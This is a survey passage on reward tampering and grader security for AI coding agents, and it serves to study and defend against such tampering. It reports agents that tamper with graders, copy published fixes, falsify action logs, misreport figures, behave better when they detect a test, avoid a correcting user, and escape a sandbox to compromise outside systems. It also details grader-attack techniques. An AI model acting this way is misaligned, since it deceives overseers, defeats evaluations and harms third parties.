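Penalizing detected tampering still leaves an agent with an incentive to tamper in ways the detector misses. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested this penalty in a simulated three-dimensional world. Their agent collects apples, and its reward is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. They trained a detector on examples of tampering and tested it on another agent, where it caught every case. Then they trained a new agent with a penalty for detected tampering. The agent eventually learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector.

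In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem in language models and propose a different use for the detector. When it flags an attempt to cheat, the developers confine what the model learns from that attempt to a separate group of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could also prevent cheating that the monitors couldn't detect. It is not yet known whether the method works at the scale of current models.

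A more ambitious approach is to design training so that tampering doesn't benefit the agent even if nobody notices it. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that judge their plans by their current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by rewriting the function, because it judges the results by the old one. But it may also resist correction. In the grid where floor tiles control the values, the initial settings reward rocks by mistake, and a user standing in the grid corrects them if the agent visits. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its behaviour will avoid the user so that it can keep collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its present settings would guide everything it does later, it has no reason to avoid the user, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

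That solution leaves the inputs open to tampering. One proposal for protecting them is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what the sensor shows. An agent that has taped pictures over its camera still believes that no diamond is there. The grader then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is much the same problem that Redwood's probe has.

Decoupled approval, proposed by Uesato and colleagues, is easier to combine with ordinary training. At each step, the agent independently draws two actions from the same probability distribution. It carries out one, and a supervisor judges how good the other would be. Training uses only that judgement. The action carried out may still tamper with the judgement, but the judgement is usually about a different action.

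A small example shows why decoupled approval removes the incentive to tamper. Suppose the agent can fix the code, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next recorded score. It chooses each half the time. If it is scored on what it just did, fixing gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, tampering adds 10 to half of all scores, whichever action the supervisor is judging. Fixing then gets 1 + 5 = 6 on average, and tampering gets 0 + 5 = 5. The gap is the same as between the deserved scores, so the agent learns to fix the code.

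Uesato and colleagues proved this for any tampering that adds the same amount to every score, and tested it in the apple world. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than a set amount.

| Source of feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average reward actually earned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
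| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that a rate of about 6% is accidental, since that agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks. Much of the improvement comes from the switch to approval. A supervisor who approves an action has already considered its long-term effects, so the agent only has to look one step ahead and has no reason to go out of its way to reach the blocks. With approval alone, the agent still tampered with the blocks whenever it happened to pass them, and separating the two actions removed most of that tampering. With another learning algorithm the effect was smaller, a drop from 26% to 12%. These figures are all averages of about two training runs.

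The method can fail if the tampering affects some judgements more than others. In the example, if tampering adds 10 only when the supervisor is judging tampering, then tampering averages 5 and fixing averages 1. A coding agent would do something similar if it changed its grader to approve anything containing a certain comment. Forcing every verdict to a pass would do less damage, because those verdicts would not favour any action and the remaining ones would still favour the fix.

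The supervisor also has to judge how good an action would be without seeing its results. In the experiment, a neural network trained on the true rewards made this judgment. A person judging a proposed change to the invoice export has only the proposal to go on, so the approach loses the benefit of measuring results far from the code. It suits steps whose value is clear in advance, which excludes many steps in programming.

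### How often current models tamper

Most published rates combine tampering with other kinds of cheating. The most recent come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. Some of the rates below come from the tracker and others from news coverage, including InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

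| Model | Runs with cheating of any kind |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one case counted as cheating, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. This did free up space, so the agent cheated without tampering with any measurement. The cheating rates are therefore upper limits on the rates of tampering in these scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios, and an agent would reach it by cheating in one of five runs of a single scenario and in none of the others. The difference between 0.8% and 1.1% therefore means very little, but the difference between 1% and 50% is meaningful.

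*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a TechRadar article apparently about the same results, carries the summary "The end of reward hacking?" There are reasons to doubt that reward hacking has ended. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, given a task with a tempting shortcut, took it in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% with one added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, much as Volkswagen's software did, a low rate on a test may partly measure how well the model recognises tests.

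On a set of such tasks that peralice is helping to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, though Gray Swan's test found the same rate for both. Fable 5.2 also misreported figures in some of its solutions so convincingly that peralice at first thought the grader was wrong to flag them. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Even so, the disagreement between the two tests is a good reason not to treat the rates from either one as the models' true rates.

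How often agents cheat also depends on what they see other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Among those that had seen an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated. If agents that check each other share a record of past work, one successful cheat may therefore affect them all, and they stop being independent sensors.

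Other tests confirm that cheating is common but don't measure how much of it is tampering. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero across 13 somewhat older models. Those rates include changes to functions involved in the evaluation, but also skipped checks and answers the agent inferred from nearby data. Developers also test for related behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, includes a test of whether the model declines to exploit a honeypot, an opening planted as bait.

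Planted openings make cheating easier to count, because the environment can automatically record whether an agent used one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds them to a well-known set of programming and command-line tasks, so the count doesn't depend on a person or a model spotting the cheating. Comparing test files before and after a run catches much of the tampering with those files, and Gabor and colleagues used this check alongside their hidden tests and model judge. Both methods miss tampering in places nobody thought to check.

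One collection of public complaints about AI agents does list tampering separately. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* uses a language model to sort the complaints into categories. Of 3,607 reports, 45 (1.2%) concern tampering with tests and 87 (2.4%) concern faking metrics, and a report can count towards both. Nobody has verified the reports, and the percentages are shares of complaints, not rates of tampering per task. They probably also understate tampering relative to other misbehaviour, because a user will notice a deleted folder but will see only a passing test if an agent tampers successfully.

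## Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach

A coding agent stops working before grading starts, but checking how its code behaves means running that code, and a running program can do whatever its user account allows. It might read a file of expected answers, replace the tool that counts passed tests, or leave a process running that changes the score later. For this reason, *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) calls running the code the difficult part of grading.

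A grader that only reads source code isn't exposed to the agent's program while it runs. The text of the code can still mislead a model that reads it. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, the grader ignores any instruction files that the agent leaves in its workspace. A running program may be able to overwrite the grader's verdict, whereas a misleading comment can only influence it.

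Every check at a distance of one or more therefore has a problem that a check at distance zero avoids. Among the checks that run code, the more distant ones are easier to separate from that code. For example, a check on the downloaded file only needs the file, so the program that produced it can run on a different machine. This makes the outer interface a convenient place for the trust boundary, though someone still has to build it.

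### A grader built for hostile code

Multi-step SWE, Zeng and colleagues' benchmark of long chains of requests, is a detailed example of how to keep the grader out of the agent's reach. It has 69 tasks with 574 steps in total, and the researchers designed its graders assuming that the agent's code might be hostile.

When the agent finishes a step, the system copies the agent's workspace into a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. It doesn't copy changes the agent made to the rest of its machine, such as altered system tools. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), where agents rebuild existing applications, the system also stops the agent's processes and freezes its files at the handover, so the work can't change during grading.

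The grader then rebuilds the program from source and ignores any compiled program in the workspace. Otherwise an agent could hand in source code that looks like honest work along with a compiled program that came from somewhere else.

The build and the tests run under a user account with few privileges, so the agent's code can't read the expected outputs or write to the file that holds the reward. The grader also stops the agent's processes before it computes the reward, and sends the score through a channel that the agent's code can't write to, so a leftover process can't replace a fail with a pass. The step earns zero if the build fails, if fewer tests run than expected, or if grading takes too long, so the agent can't gain by stopping the tests from running.

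*RecreationWorld* treats isolation failures differently, voiding the run instead of lowering the score. That seems right when the sandbox is at fault, since a zero would be as misleading about the agent's ability as a pass.

The tests use only the program's outer interface, such as its command line, network protocol or file format. This mainly protects honest agents, because a correct program can't fail for having unexpected function names, a problem that occurred in SWE-bench Pro. It also keeps the grader from handling objects inside the agent's program, like the one GPT-5 made equal to any string. The few checks that read source code enforce rules stated in the instructions, such as which programming language to use.

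In the 18 tasks about making code faster, the grader creates its inputs at grading time. It uses one set to test correctness and another to test speed, so a program can't store its answers during the first test and return them during the second. Other tasks use official test suites, which are public, so an agent could put the expected answers in its code. For these tasks, the grader adds altered versions of the tests. For example, it changes the account balances in a task about the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

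The last precaution is to check the running system instead of its configuration files. In one task, the agent upgrades a web application through successive versions of Rails, a web framework. The grader starts the application and checks which version is running, because an agent could edit the file that lists the version without upgrading anything.

Isolation can't stop a model from reproducing code from its training data. The speed tasks start from public libraries with the fast code removed, so a model could pass by reproducing that code. Zeng and colleagues looked for copied code in 252 attempts at steps of one task. In the median attempt, 9% of the lines the agent added also appeared in the original project, and the maximum was 21%. Some of these matches are chance, since short lines of code are often alike. The results make wholesale copying unlikely but don't rule it out, because the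 method misses code that an agent has renamed or reformatted.

### What got past the early graders

During development, Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders with submissions designed to earn the reward without doing the work. After each successful attack, they added a check and tested it against both the attack and an honest solution. They describe six of these attacks.

| Project | Type of attack | Result before the repair | Repair |
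|---|---|---|---|
| File-sharing server | Overwriting the score | Step passed | Score sent through a protected channel |
| Java testing project | Replacing the test runner | Step passed | Grader's own runner takes priority |
| Go programming tools | Reading the expected outputs | 62 of 133 cases passed | Agent's code can't read those files |
| Data-format compiler | Handing in the official program in disguise | Step passed | Search of all the agent's files, including compressed ones |
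| Rails application | Switching off warnings about outdated code | Warning check passed | Warnings captured inside the running program |
| Cryptography library | Returning stored outputs for repeated inputs | 194 times faster, against 38 for the reference solution | Inputs changed on every timed call |

The first three attacks show why measuring a program's behavior at its outer interface isn't enough. The grader was meant to judge what the finished program did, but the agent's code could reach the score, the test runner or the answers. The repairs put these out of the agent's reach without moving the measurement any further from the code.

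Isolation wouldn't have stopped the attack on the cryptography library. The grader timed the code correctly but reused inputs, so the code could look up its earlier answers. Such a shortcut would also be hard to catch by rejecting implausible speeds. When the researchers later tested nine models, the median speedup among correct results was 3.7x, but the highest was 215x, which could be excellent work or a trick that the graders missed.

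The fix for the Rails application made the result harder to fake by moving the measurement closer to the code. The agent controlled settings that could suppress the application's warnings before they left the running process, so the grader now captures them inside it.

The researchers chose which examples to publish, and they don't say how many attacks they tried or what share succeeded. The list shows that graders written by specialists had serious holes at first, but not how many remain.

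### Locking the grader and leaving the test alone

Zeng and colleagues improved many things at once, so their results don't show how much isolation contributes. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) kept the test the same and changed only what the agent could reach. Their agents edit projects that train machine-learning models, and each project includes the script that computes the model's score. An agent can cheat by editing that script or by training the model on its test data.

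The researchers compared four arrangements. The first left both routes open. The second used a clean copy of the script, kept outside the project, to compute the score. The third blocked access to the test data during training, and the fourth combined these two protections. The researchers first ran scripted attacks, with 120 runs per arrangement for each of two language models.

| Arrangement | Editing the scoring script succeeded | Using the test data succeeded |
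|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| Clean scoring script | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

Neither protection affected the other route, so a team that locks its grader but leaves the answers readable has blocked only one of the two.

The researchers then asked agents to improve the score, without telling them to cheat. The agents edited the scoring script in half of the runs and never tried to train on the test data. Locking the script reduced successful tampering from 50% to zero, but this is nearly true by definition, because the researchers replaced the agent's reported score with their own. The measured slowdown is more informative. The median run took 25–31% longer with the script locked, apparently because the agents triggered more evaluations and each one involved extra checks. When the agent made no changes, the full set of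 protections added only about 2% to the running time.

The 50% figure is weak evidence of how often current agents tamper. Both language models were small and dated from 2024, there were only three tasks, and any edit to the scoring script counted as an attempt to tamper. The rate was also exactly half for both models, and the researchers ran two agent designs equally often, so one design may have edited the script every time and the other never.

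Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers 13 larger models and a wider set of protections. In its ordinary environment, the grading scripts and some useful extra files are stored near the agent's work, as they are in many public benchmarks. Thaman added four protections, first one at a time and then together.

| Environment | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5% |
| File names or other details changed for each run | 5.2% |
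| Intermediate steps checked | 4.4% |
| Unneeded files removed | 4.1% |
| Grader isolated and strict about the format of results | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Isolating the grader helped most, but on its own it left more than half of the cheating. All four protections together left slightly less than the 1.3% that would have remained if each had removed its share independently. Checking the intermediate steps removed about a third of the cheating by itself. This fits with the most common kind of cheating in the study, in which agents skipped a step and made up its result, because a grader that reads only the final result may never notice the missing step.

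The agents completed 83.2% of tasks in the ordinary environment and 82.8% in the protected one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Many of them could evidently do the work and had cheated because it was quicker. In one task, the model o3 had to search a large log for certain entries. It found a file containing the answers and copied them, which took two actions instead of about eight. When Thaman removed that file, o3 solved the task honestly.

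Agents cheated more when honest work was harder. Thaman made versions of the tasks with more data, tighter limits and the same opportunities to cheat. The median honest solution took 23 actions instead of 12. The rate of cheating rose for all 13 models. For o3, it rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. In the earlier formula for tamper resistance, the effort needed to cheat stayed the same while honest work took more. A grader that is secure enough for a small export may therefore need more protection when the same agent builds a whole billing system.

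### When the attacker knows the grader

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Chong Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026; not the Zeng behind Multi-step SWE) comes close to measuring isolation and secrecy separately. The researchers used 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work that originally graded the agent's work on the machine where the agent had done it. They moved each grader to its own container and copied over only the files a correct solution would be expected to change. Then a weaker model repeatedly attacked the graders while another process repaired them.

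To test the result, they told stronger models to cheat. Some of these attackers knew nothing about the grader, some had a list of published tricks, and some could read the grader's code but not edit it. The table gives the share of attempts in which Claude Opus 5 succeeded.

| What the attacker knew | Original grader | Grader in its own container | After repeated repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
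| Published tricks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The separate container more than halved the success rate of attackers that couldn't see the grader. Attackers given the published tricks now did worse than those given no advice, probably because the tricks relied on weaknesses that the container had removed. But an attacker that could read the grader's code succeeded almost as often as before. For GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the attackers, the success rate with access to the code rose from 82.4% to 89.9%. An attacker with this access doesn't need to tamper with the grader, because it can look for work that passes the tests without meeting their intent, and the container doesn't make weak tests any stricter.

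The models were told to cheat, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. But they do suggest that isolation protects much less if the agent learns exactly what the tests require. Agents often learn this, since benchmark developers publish their graders and the code may end up in training data.

An agent can still tamper with the tests when grading runs in a separate container. In one task, the agent had to repair a scientific library, and the system copied the whole project folder into the grading container. The folder included the agent's versions of the tests, which could replace the real ones. The fix was to copy only the file the agent was supposed to repair and take the tests from the grader.

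Repairs like this may not be enough when the original design is poor. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten benchmarks in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* They found that repairs held where the agent and grader were well separated but mostly failed elsewhere, including on Terminal-Bench, which grades the final state of the agent's machine.

### Running the code in one place and judging it in another

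In the Multi-step SWE graders, the agent's code and the expected answers can be in the same container, separated by file permissions. If the code got around the permissions, it could read the answers. Houlamy and colleagues built a stricter system, SplitBench, on the assumption that the agent's code will take over the whole environment where it runs.

SplitBench copies the agent's work into a fresh environment for each test or group of tests. A separate program, the Oracle, keeps the expected answers outside that environment. It sends in only the inputs, receives the outputs, and compares them with the answers. For the invoice export, it would send a month of invoices and get back a file. The agent's code could return any file, but it would have to compute the right total to pass, because it has no access to the expected total or the verdict.

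Running each test in a fresh environment closes a loophole that Houlamy and colleagues found in one Terminal-Bench task. The task asks for a single program that works in two programming languages. The original grader tested both in the same environment, so the first test could leave something behind that made the second one pass.

The Oracle is still in contact with the agent's code because it has to read what the code sends back. In one of the researchers' own graders, the Oracle set aside memory according to a number in the agent's output, so a huge number could have used up all the memory on the grading machine. Outputs that cross the boundary therefore need limits on their size and form, even if the agent can't change anything on the Oracle's side.

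The researchers converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, and kept the original tests. Coding agents did most of the conversion, at a median cost of about $10 per task. SplitBench's verdicts matched those of the original graders on 98.7% of agents' attempts, so the added security rarely changed the result of ordinary work.

The researchers then let hostile agents read all the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. None of the successful attempts relied on a flaw in SplitBench itself, and most exploited weak tests that the conversion had kept. The earlier formula for tamper resistance would predict this, since isolation doesn't make it harder to fool a check through the code alone. *BenchShield* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing benchmarks, also notes that an agent can respect every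 boundary and still exploit a weak test.

SplitBench resisted informed attackers much better than the graders that Chong Zeng and colleagues had repaired, against which Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. The attackers and the sets of tasks differed, so the size of the gap means little. The gap probably arose partly because attackers who could read the repaired graders' code could often see the expected answers in it too. If so, hiding the answers matters more than hiding the grading method, and a team could publish its grader for others to inspect while keeping only the test data private.

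### How far the boundary extends

A team can secure the grading container and still overlook something the container depends on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and each other. They were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

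The first gap was a package server inside OpenAI that the agents were allowed to install software from. The agents shared this server, which had its own internet access, and they exploited flaws in it to leave each other messages and send requests to the outside world. Houlamy and colleagues point out that a list of permitted destinations wouldn't have prevented this, because the server was on the list. The boundary therefore has to include every service the sandbox can reach, and whatever those services can reach.

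Sharing the server also made hard-to-find flaws more dangerous. Suppose each agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a particular flaw. If 1,200 agents look for it independently, there is a 70% chance that at least one will find it. If the agents can communicate, every agent may then be able to use it, not just the ones that found it. About 1,200 agents joined the main message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research.

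The investigators found that the agents had tried three ways to get a pass on tasks they couldn't solve: replacing the program they were supposed to break into, falsifying the records of their own actions, and tampering with the grading. The program, the records and the grading all have to be out of an agent's reach. The records are the easiest to forget, because a team may think of them as evidence about the test instead of as part of it. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined were false in places, though only on a small scale. A check that compares an agent's report with the log of its actions, such as the detector Yang and colleagues built, is therefore worth little unless something outside the agent's control writes the log.

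The agents also looked for information about the grader. They had found a way to work out the flags within hours, but they had read the benchmark's published paper and believed the grader would check how they got them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed without attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI says the search for solutions online was a primary driver of the incident, while METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. On either account, the agents went after evaluation material they thought was on someone else's computers. A grader's boundary should therefore include any copies of its answers or code stored elsewhere.

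The incident doesn't show how often ordinary coding agents would do this. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and it was running with reduced safeguards. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

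OpenAI has since added controls meant to ensure that compromising one service isn't enough to reach the internet. The same principle applies to much smaller projects. Suppose the agent that writes the invoice export and the container that grades it both install software from the same company server. If the agent can change a package on that server, it can change the grader without entering the grading container. The grader needs to install its tools from a separate source that the agent can't write to.

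## What correct behaviour does not show

Even if an agent can't tamper with the grader, and only a correct invoice export can pass the tests, the agent can still pass by pasting in the maintainers' published version or by writing working code that the next programmer won't be able to follow.

Unlike faults whose effects never reach the output, these problems involve no error in what the program computes. To find them, someone has to look at what the agent did or at the code it left behind.

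### Copied solutions

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team examined how shortcuts relate to passing. An automated reviewer labelled the shortcuts it found in training sessions where a Qwen model repaired real software projects.

| Shortcut | Share of sessions | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions, with or without shortcuts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving a solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
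| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing code with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the grading scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Sessions in which the model retrieved a solution, for example by finding the original programmer's change, had a pass rate 12 points above average. The link is weak, with a correlation of 0.05, and these sessions account for only about 5% of all passes. Most of the other shortcuts went with below-average pass rates. The Qwen Team attributes this to its precautions, which included deleting later changes from the projects' histories and cutting off the network for tasks that didn't need it. But agents may also take shortcuts mainly when a task is going badly. Those sessions would probably have failed anyway, and the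 table would then understate how much the shortcuts help.

Copying is far more common where nobody has taken such precautions. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. A model reviewed 731 sessions of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro, without being shown which sessions had passed. It found that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful sessions. Usually the agent had found the accepted change or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word.

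Cursor then hid the projects' histories, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If 63% of the passes in the first run were copies, they made up about 55 points of the score, yet the score fell by only 14. So the model could apparently have solved about three quarters of the copied tasks by itself. This estimate is rough, and some of the lost passes may have been on tasks whose tests check for unstated details, which are easiest to match by copying the original solution. Still, a copied solution isn't good evidence that the agent couldn't have written its own.

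In a security exercise, the agent submits only the secret string it retrieved, which gives the grader even less evidence than a program would. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 23 such exercises to 22 models. A model judge read every session, a simple program searched for suspicious commands, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, mostly by searching the web for published solutions. Counting only passes with no sign of cheating lowers the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%, and leaves GPT-5.4 with 2 of its 10 passes.

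"Cheating" is a strong word for some of this, because the agents had a web search tool and no instruction against using it to find solutions. When the researchers added such an instruction, the number of passes that involved cheating fell from 78 to 30. It fell to 11 with a sterner version that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The share of attempts that passed without cheating rose to 36.0% with the first instruction and 34.4% with the second, so here too the agents could do more of the work than they had been doing. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each model once per exercise and instruction, and they estimate that luck alone can shift a model's result by about four exercises, so the averages are more reliable than the figures for any one model.

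### Looking for the answer

Sealing the environment stops an agent from finding the answer, but the agent may still look for it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested this on 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux. The agents could read files but not change them, had no network access, and worked on copies of the projects from which Gui had removed all later changes. Nine models tried each task three times.

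Gui sorted the attempts to find the answer into three levels of severity. In the least severe, the agent uses ordinary commands to look for later changes to the project. In the next, it searches the version-control system's raw storage, where deleted changes can survive. In the most severe, it searches the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the project or for the hidden tests. Nearly every model made such attempts, usually after honest work had stalled, and they occurred at least once in 18 of the 20 tasks. The other two tasks were among the easier ones, and one only required correcting a malformed email address.

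The study counts attempts but doesn't report whether the agents' solutions were correct. Some of the attempts may also have been innocent. Listing the libraries installed on a computer falls into the most severe category, although a programmer might do that for many reasons. Gui accepts that looking through installed packages in one task was probably ordinary engineering, because the job was to repair a failing build.

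*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, by Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, has a clearer measure. In each of its 89 tasks, the agent's working folder contains a subfolder with the reference solution and the tests, and the system records any access to these files. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of tasks. A vague request to avoid unintended solutions lowered this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solutions or tests lowered it to zero. Warnings worked much less well on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which opened the files in 47.7% of tasks without a warning, 59.8% with the vague request, and 16.3% when the instructions named the folder and told it not to read the contents.

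These rates are a lower limit on all cheating, since the system records only the use of the planted files. But opening the files isn't always dishonest. A note in the folder explained their purpose and didn't forbid reading them. In one session without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its closing report, and offered to redo the task without them. GLM-5.2, which had been told not to read the folder, ran the scripts in it, reasoning that "The instruction says don't read content, not don't run." A grader that checks only the finished work would treat both sessions the same, though a user would probably trust the first agent more.

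Claude Opus 4.8, since superseded, behaved very differently in different settings. In Gui's sealed environment it made essentially no attempt to find the answers, and Gui concludes that earlier problems with Claude models have been resolved. But in the security exercises it tried to cheat on 65% of tasks when given no warning, the highest rate of the 22 models, and on none when given the sternest warning. At Cursor, it copied most of its successful solutions. Gui's agents had no web search tool and could only read and plan, which may explain part of the difference. A low rate in one environment is therefore poor evidence that a model won't copy in another.

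### Penalising shortcuts during training

The Qwen Team added a monitor to its training because precautions in the environment hadn't stopped the model from retrieving solutions. The monitor reads the record of each session, including commands, network requests, files opened and edited, and the final change, to find known patterns such as searching for the original fix or opening a web page that displays it. Training then lowers the reward for the shortcut. A reviewing agent periodically checks recent sessions for new tricks, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list of patterns.

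The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three benchmarks made from real projects. The last row of the table is the sum of the other two.

| Average over three benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed but triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A comparison of pass rates alone would have favoured the model that copied more. During training without the monitor, the share of clean passes fell sharply towards the end, while the overall pass rate could still rise.

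The monitor that shaped the training also determines what counts as a clean pass. The second model learned to avoid the patterns on the list. It could have done so by working honestly or by finding shortcuts the list doesn't cover, and either would raise its share of clean passes. The agent in Uesato and colleagues' apple world, for instance, learned to tamper in ways its detector missed.

The drop in total passes is some evidence that the model works more honestly. If it had replaced each forbidden shortcut with an equally effective one that the monitor missed, it would have passed about as often as before. Regular updates to the list also make evasion harder. But the 20-point gain in clean passes probably overstates the gain in skill, because the first model may have copied many solutions that it could have written itself. Running both models with access to the published fixes blocked,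 as Cursor did, would measure the gain without relying on the monitor.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

An agent can also do all the work itself and still leave code that nobody wants to keep. In a study from March 2026, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, nearly all of which had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes become part of a project. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written for the same projects, without knowing which changes were written by models.

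The projects had accepted all of the human-written changes years before, but the four maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them. The researchers therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so an approval rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

Their reasons varied. Some changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which no test of behaviour could reveal. Others didn't fix the reported problem or broke something else, and better tests could have caught those. A perfect behavioural check would therefore miss less than the figure of one half suggests.

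The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and a chance to revise, which made the comparison harder on the models. The maintainers also agreed to overlook missing tests, which made it more lenient. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, and later models may well write code that maintainers like better. The researchers found some sign that test scores were improving faster than maintainers' approval, but it disappeared when they included only the models that had been the best available at their release.

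A team can check some of this through behaviour by asking for another change. If the first agent wrote export code that nobody can follow, a second agent will probably struggle to add a column for sales tax, and a test of the new column may fail. The long chains of requests that Gupta and Zeng and colleagues used work partly in this way. However, a later request can also fail because of an old mistake in otherwise readable code. Agents may also cope with messy code better than people do, in which case the chain would go smoothly until a person had to take over.

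### Rewarding results or steps

If results leave so much out, developers could reward an agent for how it works (process supervision) rather than for its results (outcome supervision). Researchers disagree about which is harder to game.

In a 2022 essay for the research organisation Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for supervising the process a system follows. A system that learns from results alone will do whatever scores well on the chosen measure, including corrupting the sensors if that's easier than doing the work. They prefer to break a task into steps that people understand and judge each step on its merits. People already trust some work on this basis. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the plan, though nobody had seen a similar telescope do so. The approach also suits tasks whose results arrive too late to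 learn from, such as forecasting decades ahead.

In their Ought essay, Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training on the final result nearly always performs best on any single measure. Image recognition and language processing began with structured systems, and systems trained end to end replaced them. One reader commented that developers would face strong pressure to make the same switch again. Another comment suggests that people's limited time for supervision may be better spent specifying the desired outcome.

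A later proposal makes the argument for process supervision more precise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are concerned with reward hacks that take several steps, where an early step sets up a later one. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For a task with two steps, the difference from ordinary training lies in what the agent earns for the first:

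ordinary training: r₁ + r₂

MONA: r₁ + a₁

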